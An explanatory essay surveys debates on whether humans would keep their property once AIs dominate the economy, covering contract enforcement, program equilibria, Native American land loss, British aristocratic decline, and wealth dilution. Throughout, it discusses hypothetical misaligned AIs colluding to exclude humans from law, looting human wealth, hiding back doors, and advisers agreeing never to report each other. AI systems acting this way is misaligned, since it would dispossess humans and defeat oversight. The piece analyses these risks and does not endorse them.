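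In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson puts most of his hope in strict enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts. Older generations would save for their later years and pay younger ones to keep certain loyalties. If courts enforced these agreements as routinely as any others, he thinks, later generations would hesitate to break them for fear that contracts in general would break down. He considers this much easier than proving mathematically that every future AI will have benign values, though he accepts that it might not work in every scenario.

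Marta's shares fit this plan well, because AIs could hold the same shares on the same terms. Her state pension doesn't, because only humans draw it, so a legislature could abolish it without affecting any contract between AIs. Special rights for humans, such as a fund reserved for them, may help while they last, but they also mark humans out as a group that AIs could treat differently.

Rules that apply equally to humans and AIs can still harm humans more. A reader of *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. They would pay for the oxygen of everyone already alive, but anyone born later would have to buy it at market rates. The same reader suggested that hyperinflation could wipe out all inherited wealth. Neither measure would have to mention humans, and hyperinflation would also hurt any AI with old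 savings. Fear of setting a precedent would do little to stop AIs from charging for oxygen, because they don't breathe.

### What AIs might inherit from human law

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, makes a more hopeful case. He distinguishes an AI that does what you want because it shares your values from one that does so because you pay it. A machine that cares only about paperclips could take a job, do it properly and spend its wages on paperclips. It would not need to take over the world, a risky way to get them. People would live on their capital and on older legal privileges such as welfare payments.

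Barnett's argument rests partly on his expectation that AIs will inherit human norms, legal traditions and social conventions. Taking humans' wealth would then be unpopular among AIs, much as taking old people's wealth is unpopular today, even though old people could not defend it by force. He also thinks each generation of AIs will expect newer models to make it obsolete, so AIs may not want a custom of taking what the obsolete own.

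The comparison with old age fits humans better than it fits AIs. Almost every young person hopes to be old one day, and most have parents. An AI will never be human, though it may well become outdated. If its successor will pursue the same goals, it can hand over everything it owns without losing anything it cares about. If its successor will have different goals, it has a strong interest in a law that protects outdated agents. A pension scheme open to both outdated AIs and retired humans would give such AIs a reason to defend it, and it would no longer single out humans.

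Inherited custom could restrain even an AI that doesn't care about people, since an agent can value keeping contracts without caring who benefits. But training would have to give the AI its makers' respect for ownership despite failing to give it the goals they intended. This is possible, but Barnett does not show that it is likely, and he says that some cultural assimilation and a leaning towards compromise may still be necessary. Human legal tradition also includes the Homestead Act, under which settlers respected each other's titles to land that Native Americans had lost without compensation.

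Barnett's critics expect misaligned AIs to obey the law only until they have gathered enough wealth and trust to ignore it safely, and then to divide everything among themselves. Barnett doubts that all AIs would form a natural coalition against all humans. He adds that people who are easy to defeat are also no threat. Jeff Bezos, for example, does not rob minimum-wage workers to protect his power. AIs much better than people at accumulating wealth would also have the most to lose if property rights became less secure.

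This deals well with the idea that AIs would attack people out of fear, but less well with greed, because a harmless owner's house is still worth taking for its zinc gutters if taking it is easy enough. One critic asked Barnett to imagine AIs that care about people roughly as much as people care about flies, in a world where mining cities for raw materials is worth far more than human labour. Barnett answered that people would still have capital and pensions, and that AIs would uphold the laws that protect them because they want stable law for themselves. But people keep strict property law among themselves without giving flies any property rights, and AIs could likewise have law that gives humans none.

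## The objection that AIs would leave humans out of their law

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain why they expect AIs to have law that gives humans nothing. They think one AI may well come to dominate the rest, or several may merge. But they argue that even if many separate AIs last and enforce something like property law among themselves, humans would lose what they own.

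### The hen's eggs and the city owned by mice

Two AIs can agree to leave each other's property alone unless they have negotiated a trade. This requires them to recognise each other's holdings, but not those of humans. Suppose each AI owns 10 units of wealth and humans own 80. The AIs keep 10 each if they honour every existing title, but if they honour only each other's, they can split the humans' 80 and end up with 50 each, less whatever they spend overcoming human resistance.

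Hanson argued that AIs would see a robbery of humans as a precedent and fear for their own property. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if a man takes eggs from a hen in his barn, you would not conclude that he is a thief or refuse to do business with him. Similarly, an AI could take from humans all the time and never cheat another AI. In the earlier example with ten AIs, looting was already profitable once a clear line between humans and AIs cut the chance of a second robbery to 20 per cent. If AIs saw humans as the man sees his hen, that chance would be close to zero, so the looters would have almost nothing to fear.

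Yudkowsky and Soares's other example is a city in which ordinary mice make all the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it. The law requires the human residents to obey the mice and gives the mice most of the city's property. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when this arrangement would end or what would replace it, but they predict that the humans would end up with almost all the power and that the mice would no longer own most of the city.

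In the example, the mice start with nearly everything, so the residents have a lot to gain by changing the law. If the mice owned only one field on the edge of the city, the residents might not bother. The example is therefore a better argument that humans could not keep most of the world than that they would lose everything.

### Programs that read each other

People rely on courts, deposits and reputations partly because they can't see into each other's minds. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AIs could inspect each other's minds, or redesign themselves so that other AIs can verify their honesty. Game theorists have studied a simple version of this.

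In a prisoner's dilemma between two AIs, each can respect the other's property or raid it. Each gets 3 if both respect it and 1 if both raid. If only one raids, it gets 5 and its victim gets 0. Whatever the other AI does, an AI gets more by raiding (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). So if they meet only once and can't make binding commitments, both raid and each gets 1.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program equilibrium*, considered players who submit computer programs that choose for them. A program is a file, so each player's program can read the other's text and compare it with its own. Suppose both AIs submit the same program, which respects the other's property if the other program is identical to it and raids otherwise. The texts match, so both AIs respect each other's property and get 3. If one AI submits a raiding program instead, the texts differ, so the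 other program raids too and the AI that switched gets 1. Neither AI can gain by switching programs, even though they meet only once and have no court. *Characterising simulation-based program equilibria* calls such programs CliqueBots and traces the idea back to the 1980s.

Exact matching is fragile, because two honest programs that differ by a single space would raid each other. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) offers a more tolerant design. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, the program respects the other's property unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it. Each level of simulation has a 5 per cent chance of ending the chain with "respect", so the chain has 20 levels on average, and both programs then copy that answer. Against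 this design, a program that always raids would get 5 one time in twenty and 1 the rest of the time. Its average would be 1.2, much worse than the 3 it could have had by respecting the other's property.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this general kind can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others were hostile. If humans could secure nothing against hostile AIs, one such outcome leaves them with nothing. But AIs could also submit programs that cooperate only with programs that leave humans alone. Mutual inspection therefore makes it easier for AIs to exclude humans, but would work just as well to protect them. How AIs use it depends on what they want, and AIs indifferent to humans would have little reason to protect them.

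None of this works unless each player can read the program the other will actually run and knows that nobody will change it later. Unless the two programs are identical, each player also has to work out what the other's program will do. Guive Assadi objects in *The case for AI property rights* that neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Copies of one model could avoid this problem because they can compare files without understanding them, but AIs of different designs could not. A jointly built successor has a similar problem, since one party could hide a back door in it that less skilled parties would miss.

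Marta could not take part. She has no source code to submit, and she couldn't check an AI's program if she saw it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people could not help build a joint successor, because they couldn't tell a fair design from one that would cheat them. An AI might learn to predict Marta by simulating her or training a model on human data, as Assadi and the host, Daniel Filan, discuss in episode 48 of the AXRP podcast (2026). The AI would then know whether she keeps her promises, but she would still know nothing about the AI.

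A human could hire AIs to inspect other AIs, much as people hire lawyers. Competing advisers would build track records, and she could reward any that reported another's betrayal. But two advisers might agree on everything she can check within three months and disagree about what will happen in five years. If her advisers were misaligned and could read each other's programs, they could also agree never to report each other.

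### Animals and the ice cream seller

Assadi doubts that the comparison with animals tells us much. He borrows Katja Grace's argument that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that the two can't communicate. If ants could understand an offer, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes. Humans can understand offers from AIs. Assadi compares humans to a man who sells ice cream on a beach. The man may understand nothing about Amazon's corporate structure or software, yet Amazon does not take his property. Assadi thinks AIs would similarly include humans in any commerce humans can understand, as long as both started out in the same property system.

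However, the ice cream seller is also safe because police and courts would stop Amazon. His safety shows that a state can protect a weak owner, but not that a state run by AIs would protect Marta.

In the podcast, Filan points out that animals seem to grasp one rule, "don't kill me", and people kill them anyway. Assadi replies that animals don't follow the rule themselves. But his main argument is that AIs will treat humans well because they fear what stronger AIs will later do to them, and that doesn't require the weak to reciprocate. By the same reasoning, Filan says, people should already be sparing pigs for fear of how AIs will treat people. Assadi answers that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. Filan notes that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, even though they think about stronger AIs all the time. This is only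 weak evidence against Assadi's argument, since one person who gives up meat can hardly expect to change how AIs behave.

Filan also suggests that AIs could draw the line between those who still do useful work and those who don't. Useful AIs would then have no reason to feel threatened when humans lost their property. Assadi replies, much as Barnett does, that those AIs will expect to become obsolete too.

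Some AIs might be so capable that they never have to worry about losing the law's protection themselves. In an example from the podcast, such AIs do 60 per cent of the work and weaker ones do the other 40 per cent. If the weaker AIs see humans being robbed, they might go on strike or demand higher wages. Filan says the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and use their computers to run copies of themselves. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs might destroy the computers first. Neither claims to know how well the strongest AIs could protect the computers.

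### How American law treated Native land

Yudkowsky and Soares mention that, until fairly recently, people did not respect the property of humans from other cultures. The United States is a good test case because its settlers had well-developed property law among themselves while taking most of the land from Native Americans.

In 1773 and 1775, private buyers acquired land northwest of the Ohio River from Native nations. The University of Minnesota Law Library's *Johnson v. M'Intosh* describes how William M'Intosh bought some of the same land from the US government in 1818, and how the heirs of an earlier buyer, Thomas Johnson, sued to remove him. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for M'Intosh in 1823. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that Britain had gained title to the land by "discovering" it and that the United States had taken over that title. Native nations kept only a right of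 occupancy, which meant they could live on the land and use it as they wished but could sell it only to the government.

The doctrine of discovery resembles the deal between the two AIs. According to the court's summary of *Johnson & Graham's Lessee v. McIntosh*, discovery was the basis of title between the European nations, which recognised it in their wars, negotiations and treaties with each other. It settled whose land was whose between France and Britain, and the people who lived there had no part in the agreement. In his opinion in the same case, *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, Marshall wrote that European governments granted land to settlers while Native people still possessed it.

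Having only one permitted buyer also lowers the price. When Marta bargained with a single company over the strip of her garden, they settled on 30,000 euros, though the strip was worth 50,000 to the company. If several companies could bid for it, she might get close to 50,000. Native nations could not make buyers compete, and could ask even less if the government might let settlers move in without paying. A similar rule for humans would let Marta stay in her house but sell it only to one AI agency. The agency could sell the title to a data-centre company while she was still living there.

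The United States ratified about 370 treaties with Native nations between 1778 and 1871, and acquired much of their land through these treaties. Thomas Jefferson, president from 1801 to 1809, wanted Native nations to take up modern farming, which needs less land than hunting, and to give up the land they no longer needed. The Cherokees took up modern farming and adopted a government modelled on the American one. Settlers moved onto their land anyway, and in the 1830s President Andrew Jackson's administration sided with the settlers.

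In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but the ruling did not prevent the Cherokees' removal. Three years later a small group of Cherokees, acting without their government's authority, signed a treaty that gave up all the nation's land in the east for $5 million. The Senate ratified it by a single vote, and in 1838 the army forced most of the remaining Cherokees to move west.

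Assadi argues that this was bad policy even for the United States, because it gave other Native nations less reason to trust its offers and so made later wars more costly. He blames racism and the government's inability to keep settlers out, neither of which would necessarily affect a calculating AI. But in the podcast he calls Jefferson's plan economically rational, though not necessarily just. He describes it as a partly forced sale that might have left Native nations with a tenth of their land. So even if AIs were as rational as Assadi expects, humans could lose most of what they own.

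Filan also worries that property rights are hard to restore once someone has broken them. He imagines that each AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of taking human property. If 200 such AIs act independently, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one does so, and others may then follow. Assadi replies that AIs could police each other to protect the system, as the United States should have policed the settlers.

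The Dawes Act of 1887 went further and gave Native people individual titles. It allowed the president to divide reservations into private plots, usually 160 acres for the head of a family. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years. After that, the owner had an ordinary title and could sell the land, but the state could also tax it. The government could buy the surplus land left after the division and open it to settlers. John Collier, the federal Commissioner of Indian Affairs, told Congress in 1934 that Native landholdings had shrunk from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million. Most of the lost land was surplus, but owners also lost many plots through sales, debts and unpaid taxes.

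This is a problem for the view that people are safe once they belong to the same property system as the strong. The families who received plots had the same kind of title as their white neighbours, and many still lost their land. But they did not enter the system on equal terms, because Congress broke up the reservations without needing their consent and decided which land counted as surplus.

The comparison with AI fails in some ways that favour humans. Native nations faced a legal system that foreigners had brought with them, whereas AIs would start out under human law, with human and AI claims in the same registers. Assadi thinks sharing a legal system matters a great deal. The clearest case he knows of where taking everything was rational is the British colonisation of Tasmania, where the technological gap was huge and the two sides had no shared law. Other differences are less reassuring.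 Some Americans campaigned against the removal of the Cherokees because they thought it was wrong, but indifferent AIs would not object on moral grounds to humans losing their property.

### Getting from today's law to one without humans

An AI legal system that excludes humans could be stable but hard to reach from the present one. Some people made this argument in response to MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 online introduction to the risk of extinction from AI. They accept that AIs could end up treating humans as people treat farm animals. But they think that if the system grew gradually out of the present one, it would be hard to settle who the law should protect and who it should leave out.

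Suppose Marta's savings fund owns 30 per cent of a warehouse company run by AIs, and the company owes money to an AI bank. If the AIs cancelled all human claims, they would have to decide who gets the 30 per cent. The company, the bank and the other shareholders would each prefer a different answer. The AIs would also have to decide how to treat computer copies of human brains and AIs that hold money on behalf of humans. Each of these disputes gives some AIs a reason to keep the existing rules.

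AIs might instead set up a completely new system. But a new system needs users, so its designers have reason to let in as many owners as possible. Bitcoin, for example, works the same way whether or not the holder of a coin is human. If humans own 95 per cent of all wealth when the new system starts, excluding them would limit it to the other 5 per cent.

This argument weakens over time. In the earlier dilution example, the human share fell to 16 per cent after thirty years. After sixty years it would be about 0.2 per cent, and a new system would lose almost nothing by leaving humans out. By then, humans would depend on AIs having reasons to keep the old rules.

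One reason AIs might not exclude humans is that secure property can be an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by breaking the rules alone, when agents can't predict who will be powerful later. The agents must also either dislike risk or gain enough from trade, investment and specialisation. Suppose an AI owns 50 units and could gain 3.3 by helping to exclude humans, but doing so creates a 5 per cent chance that a stronger group later excludes the AI too and takes 90 per cent of its wealth. On average it would end up with about 50.9 units, so an AI that values every unit equally would go ahead. An AI that cares about percentage changes, so that halving its wealth is as bad as doubling it is good, would consider the gamble only as good as having 47.5 units for certain, so it would leave humans alone.

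Gains from trade could deter even an AI that doesn't mind risk from excluding humans, but only if excluding them would disrupt trade among AIs. If AIs can all do much the same work, they gain less from specialising and so would lose less from that disruption.

### Taxes that never mention humans

AIs might not need to exclude humans openly, because they could vote for taxes that humans can't pay. The nineteenth-century economist Henry George proposed taxing landowners on the rent their land could earn, whatever they use it for. Suppose a data-centre company would pay 60,000 euros a year to rent Marta's plot. Her tax bill would be 60,000 euros, which is more than the 48,500 she earns after thirty years of growth. An AI with a data centre next door would owe the same amount and could pay it out of its profits.

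She could not escape the tax by selling her land. A buyer would owe the same tax, so the land would be worth almost nothing, and she would be paid only for the building. Some Native families lost their plots in a similar way when their land became taxable and they couldn't pay. A tax on matter would be even harder to avoid, since she would owe money for the carbon in her own body. If there were 8 billion humans and 8 trillion AIs with one vote each, humans would have about one vote in a thousand.

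Defenders of shared property law reply that other AIs could use the same kind of tax against the AIs that voted for it, since an outdated AI might also earn too little from its land to pay. AIs that expect to fall behind would therefore have a reason to oppose high land taxes, although those with the newest hardware might benefit for a long time. Defenders also point out that people tolerate the Amish, who reject much modern technology, even though others might make more money from Amish land. But the Amish can vote, and their neighbours are unlikely to want them dead.

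Savings offer better protection. If Marta had put 100,000 euros into a fund that grew by 20 per cent a year along with the AI economy, she would have about 23.7 million euros after thirty years and could easily pay the tax. This works only if humans can invest on the same terms as AIs and the AIs don't tax her fund as well.

### Premises that decide the dispute

The risk that AIs would leave humans out of their law depends heavily on whether AIs of different designs can verify each other's intentions. If only copies can trust each other, many groups will still need courts and contracts to deal with each other, and the same law could protect humans. If any two capable AIs can check each other easily, they will have much less need for a law that also covers humans. Human brains are even harder to read than neural networks, and AIs could help to design successors that are easier to inspect,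 so Assadi's objection about opacity may apply more to early AIs than to later ones.

The objection's strength also depends on whether abilities vary gradually or a large gap separates humans from all AIs. If abilities vary gradually, many AIs would be weaker than others and would have reason to worry about any rule that let the strong exclude the weak. Assadi expects a long period in which AIs are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. He thinks a sudden jump in AI ability is unlikely, but admits that his argument would fail if one happened. Filan thinks AIs might instead make a leap in coordination comparable to the invention of language, one that humans could not follow. Assadi accepts that this could happen, but replies that some AIs would probably miss the leap too, and would then have the same reason as humans to want secure property.

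Even if AIs distrust each other and differ widely in ability, they could agree on a land tax that most of them could afford but many humans could not. Humans would need some way to block it, such as a constitutional limit on land taxes that nobody could change without a majority of human votes. That would be a special right for humans, and AIs that wanted the land would have reason to abolish it.

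## British landowners and the dilution of human wealth

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that humans who kept a veto over land taxes could still lose their place in the economy through ordinary investment and trade. He is responding to people who expect humanity to become a rentier class, living off rent, interest and dividends while AIs do the work. Even if humans start out owning all the capital and the change is slow and peaceful, Millidge expects their share of wealth to fall towards zero. He cites the landed aristocracy as a precedent. It owned most capital and ran politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but lost its dominance within one or two centuries.

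### How people who own everything could fall behind

Before industrialisation, capital was mostly farmland. Factories, canals and railways were new kinds of capital with riskier but much higher returns, so industrialists who started with little could overtake landowners. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, such as computing power and AI systems themselves, and the owners of today's capital may be poorly placed to profit from them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell thinks an ordinary house is especially poorly suited to an automated economy, because it doesn't help make chips, robots or energy. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of the value of Marta's house comes from the building and from being near other people.

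She could try to keep up by investing in everything, as a landowner in 1800 could have mortgaged his estate and bought shares in every new industry. But in a boom most of the growth goes to new firms, while an ordinary index fund buys only firms already listed on a stock exchange. Suppose listed firms are worth 80 and belong to humans, while new private firms are worth 20 and belong to AIs. If the listed firms grow by 3 per cent a year and the new ones by 30 per cent, after ten years they are worth about 108 and 276. The human share falls from 80 per cent to 28, although no investor loses money. Some new firms also need so little outside money that investors can never buy a large stake. Trammell reports that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

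Owners also fail to capture all the value their capital creates. Suppose humans own all the computing power and rent it to three AI firms, which could earn 100, 70 and 40 from an hour of it. If the owners knew these figures, they could charge each firm its maximum and collect 210. Since they don't, they set one price for everyone. The most profitable price is 70, at which two firms rent and the owners collect 140. The most productive firm keeps 30, which it can use to buy capital of its own.

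Millidge thinks feudal landlords charged each tenant close to the maximum rent, because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield and tenants had no other way to live. Landowners couldn't do this to mill owners, who knew much more than the landowners about what a mill could earn on a given site. Landowners also had to compete for mill owners, because there were many landowners and few people able to run a mill.

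Even people who keep their shares may lose control over what companies do. An investor with money in thousands of companies has little reason to study any one of them, while each company's managers work on it every day. Shareholders can prevent the worst abuses but rarely direct the business. AI managers would be faster and better informed than human ones, and would work in industries that their investors barely understood. Millidge therefore suspects that humans could permanently lose control while they still legally own most of the economy.

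### A small leak, compounded

Suppose that in each round of investment 1 per cent of the wealth humans hold ends up with AIs, and that none of it ever comes back. Humans own 99 per cent of everything after one round, 98.01 per cent after two, and 0.99ⁿ after n rounds. Their share has halved when

n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69.

If 10 per cent leaks away each round, the share held by the owners of existing capital halves in about 7 rounds. Millidge guesses that these owners get less than half of the value created in a real economy, in which case their share would more than halve in a single round.

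Meanwhile humans keep getting richer. If the economy doubles each round, human wealth grows by a factor of 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 per round with a 1 per cent leak. With a 10 per cent leak the factor is 1.8, so after seven rounds people own less than half of the economy but are about 61 times as rich as before.

People's share of wealth falls half as fast if they keep all their existing wealth and lose only part of the growth.

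| Leak per round | Taken from | Rounds until the human share halves | Human wealth after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All human wealth | 69 | × 1.98 |
| 1% | Growth only | 138 | × 1.99 |
| 10% | All human wealth | 7 | × 1.80 |
| 10% | Growth only | 14 | × 1.90 |

The slower version fits land better because land lasts. Capital that wears out has to be replaced, and its owners can lose more value each time they replace it. Trammell cites an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, lose 30 per cent of their value each year.

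Millidge adds that faster growth makes each round shorter. An economy that grows by 20 per cent a year doubles every 3.8 years, so if humans lost 10 per cent of all their wealth with each doubling, their share would halve in about 25 years. At 3 per cent growth, the halving would take about 150 years.

These calculations assume a constant leak, equal returns for humans and AIs, and no spending by either. They also assume that humans never regain any wealth by taxing AIs or selling them things. With a leak of 1 per cent, humans would lose half their share only after the economy had doubled 69 times, to about 600 billion billion times its original size. Growth would reach physical limits long before then. Much therefore depends on the size of the leak, for which Millidge offers only a historical analogy, not a measurement.

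### What happened to British landowners

Two centuries ago, farm estates were the main component of Britain's capital, according to the economist John Kay. Capital was also large relative to income. Total wealth in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe equaled six to seven years of national income, according to Piketty and Zucman's *Capital is Back* (2013). *The Metamorphoses of Capital*, a set of lecture notes on Thomas Piketty's work, describes how buildings, business capital and financial assets later replaced farmland. So far, this history fits Millidge's account.

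But landowners could also own other things. In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton (2024) used probate records, which value what people leave when they die, to find out how rich landowners stayed. They looked for the records of every hereditary peer (the holder of an inherited title such as duke or baron) who died between 1858 and 2018, and found them for 3,074 of 4,014.

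Historians have often blamed the landowners' decline on the farming slump that began in the 1870s, when cheap American grain reached Britain. In 1885 the Duke of Marlborough said that half the land in England would be for sale the next day if anyone wanted to buy it. Farmland lost almost two thirds of its value by the early twentieth century. Yet over the same period the average peer's wealth rose after inflation and kept pace with national income per person. From the 1930s to the 1970s farmland prices rose at least sixfold, but peers' wealth did not rise with them.

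Peers' average wealth fell later, from over £20 million in today's money in the first decades of the twentieth century to about £5 million, according to an article in The Conversation about the same research. Bond and Morton date the turning point to peers who inherited their titles shortly after the First World War. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), an earlier paper from the project, dates the start of the serious decline to the Second World War. The dates may differ partly because a peer who inherited in 1922 might not appear in the probate records until he died in the 1950s.

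Other rich Britons' share of the country's wealth fell too. The richest 1 per cent owned about 70 per cent of it around 1900 and less than 20 per cent in the early 1980s. In most years the average peer was still several times as rich as the average member of that 1 per cent.

So there is little sign that new industry displaced peers from the top of the wealth distribution, partly because successful businessmen became peers themselves. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* finds that these new peers were much richer than the old landed ones, which hid a decline among the old families between the wars. The difference later disappeared, which suggests that the landed families did not decline mainly because they failed to move into industry. If they had, families whose money came from business should have kept their lead.

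Taxes fit the timing better. The top rate of inheritance tax was 8 per cent in 1894, 40 per cent in 1920 and 80 per cent by 1950. Estates were on average nearly £10 million smaller, in 2018 money, among peers who inherited after the 1920 increase than among those who inherited before it. However, once Bond and Morton allow for the falling wealth of the rich in general, the tax rate when a peer inherited no longer has a clear effect. The rate when he died still does, and they suspect this mostly reflects tax avoidance. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* cites Neil Cummins's estimate that hidden wealth explains 20 to 32 per cent of the apparent decline among the richest Britons up to 1992.

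The effect of the vote is harder to measure, and Bond and Morton's models don't include it, but the order of events suggests it may have mattered. The House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911, nearly all men and most women over 30 gained the vote in 1918, and Parliament doubled the top inheritance tax in 1919. The war had also left the government short of money. Nairn quotes the historian F. M. L. Thompson's estimate that as much as a quarter of England changed hands in the few years after the war, much of it bought by tenant farmers.

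None of this evidence shows what percentage each cause contributed, and the records have serious gaps. They begin in 1858, when industrialisation was well under way. Bond and Morton also leave out land that was legally tied to a family, which included most of the great estates, so their failure to find a link with farm prices is weaker evidence than it seems. Average wealth per peer can also hide dilution. If every peer stays 100 times as rich as the average person while the rest of the population doubles, the peers' share of national wealth roughly halves. This effect matters more with AIs, because their numbers can grow much faster than the Victorian population did.

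The British case shows that owners can lose a dominant position without a revolution. It is weaker evidence for Millidge's market mechanisms, because the clearest losses came after landowners had lost control of Parliament. Millidge expects the opposite order, with human political power outlasting human economic power.

### Outbidding for land and energy

The descendants of those landowners have antibiotics and air travel, and Millidge thinks most of them live better than their ancestors did. He expects humans to be much better off than today, at least during a long transition. Whether that would last depends on how far AIs want the same scarce things as people.

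Human access to resources such as energy can shrink quickly. In the earlier dilution example, humans started with 95 units of wealth and AIs with 5. After thirty years, humans had 231 and AIs had 1,187. Suppose that incomes are proportional to wealth, and that humans spend a tenth of their income on energy while AIs spend two fifths. At the start, humans account for 83 per cent of spending on energy, so at a single market price they get 83 per cent of the supply. Thirty years later they get less than 5 per cent. For humans to use as much energy as before, the total supply would have to grow almost eighteenfold, or about 10 per cent a year. The supply of electricity might grow that fast, but the supply of land can't, so people who rent would end up with about an eighteenth of the land they had.

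In practice people would spend more of their income on energy and food before going without, leaving less for everything else. They might struggle to pay for food yet have endless entertainment, because the thinking needed to produce it would be cheap. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies may also stop producing what people need if AI customers are more profitable, and that supply chains built for humans could then decay.

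Trammell estimates that owners of natural resources currently receive about 5 per cent of world income, and he sees few signs of a rise. He assumes their share would approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories filled the planet, but thinks that could be a long way off.

That outcome would reverse the British story, because landowners would collect nearly all the income. Unless the government taxed away the rent, Marta could let her plot to the data-centre company and live well somewhere cheaper. Tenants would lose, as would anyone who had sold land while it was cheap, perhaps to an AI that foresaw the shortage.

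### Why a state might stop protecting people

Owning land would help humans only while a state enforced their titles. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. A government that needs skilled workers and motivated soldiers has reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. People tend to notice elections but overlook this dependence, because every state so far has had it.

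Suppose it costs a government 10,000 euros a year to educate and protect one citizen, and her work brings in 15,000 euros in tax. Even a government that cared only about revenue would pay. If automation cuts her tax bill to 1,000 euros, the same government could save 9,000 euros a year by abandoning her.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Governments that don't need to tax their citizens tend to listen to them less, and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. But citizens who lose influence don't always lose income, since some oil states have paid their citizens generously. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Its case suggests that institutions built before the money arrives can survive it, though Norway still needs its citizens' labour.

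Force matters as well as money. Today's police and soldiers come from the population they control, and can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising. Machines could replace them and might predict protests before they start. AIs could draft and interpret laws too complicated for people to understand. A legislature might still meet and citizens might still vote, but with little effect on what the state did.

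Sharing out the profits of AI would not remove this danger. If people lived on government payments instead of wages, the government would no longer depend on their taxes and could threaten to stop paying them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that redistribution solves an economic problem by making people rely even more on a government that has less reason to care about them.

This process takes time, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) objects instead that almost every rich country already supports people whose labour brings in little, such as disabled and elderly people. This shows that a state can do so for a long time, but it is less reassuring about a state that needs nobody's labour, because these groups currently share a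 government with workers whom it needs.

### The case that owners would keep their share

Trammell expects capital to matter much more after full automation, by which he means that machines could supply a close substitute for every good and service. Until now, capital has needed workers to use it, and a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As the rich accumulated capital, each extra unit therefore earned less, while wages rose. Capital's share of income in developed countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent. Robots would remove this limit, because new machines could operate other machines, and capital's share would approach 100 per cent. *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Philip Bond and Lukas Kremens, 2023) uses a separate model to derive a condition under which all national income goes to the owners of capital.

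If humans own the machines, they would collectively receive everything, but most individuals might get very little. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Trammell measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. For American incomes it is now 0.42. If everyone lived off capital and all wealth earned the same return, it would rise to about 0.75, the current figure for wealth. Differences in saving could push it higher.

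AIs could also overtake humans in wealth by saving more. Trammell argues that when capital produces everything, those who save the most will eventually own it. He is writing about rich families, but the same reasoning applies to AIs that own capital. Suppose humans own 95 per cent of wealth and AIs 5 per cent, and both earn the same return. If humans spend 3 per cent of their wealth each year and AIs reinvest everything, AIs catch up after about 97 years, even if no wealth leaks from humans to AIs.

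In Trammell's world this can't happen, because the AIs are capital that people own and pass on to their heirs. In the example with three AI firms, the 30 that the best firm kept would go to its human owners. A critic who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* objected in a comment that AIs would probably end up owning the capital, and cited Millidge. But Millidge also thinks humans could keep their position if they prevented AIs from trading, copying themselves and supporting themselves independently, and he sees little commercial reason to build AIs that do these things. The disagreement is largely about whether the ban on AIs owning capital would hold. A misaligned AI might divert profits even if it legally owned nothing.

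Taxes could return some of the gains to people without capital. Trammell thinks full automation makes this easier in one way, because governments would no longer have to let people keep high incomes as a reward for hard work. Philip Bond and Kremens also favour a tax-funded basic income. But capital can move to countries with lower taxes. Suppose two countries hold equal amounts of capital, one raises its taxes, and investors put all their new money into the other. At a 5 per cent return, the low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the high-tax country after roughly a decade. At a 100 per cent return, this would take less than a year. The low-tax country might soon be strong enough to ignore sanctions. Capital might also move to the open sea or into space, where no country could tax it. Trammell concludes that a lasting tax would need worldwide agreement.

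He is more hopeful about democracy, because people who aren't needed for production might keep political power if they could still cause enough damage to be worth listening to. The same critic replied that a biological weapon mostly threatens other people and would hardly worry a state that ran on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have a reason to keep the population small and closely watched. This seems right for a state run by indifferent AIs, and it suggests that people would need leverage over the machines themselves.

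### Who would enforce the shares and taxes

The forecast that owners will end up with nearly everything assumes that somebody still enforces ownership. Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* reports that the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to imagine that AI dominates everything while property law stays as it is. The two could coexist if the AIs are obedient or if, as Hanson expects, they want the law for themselves. Trammell's essay explores what follows from a standard model of capital and growth, and doesn't try to show that either condition will hold.

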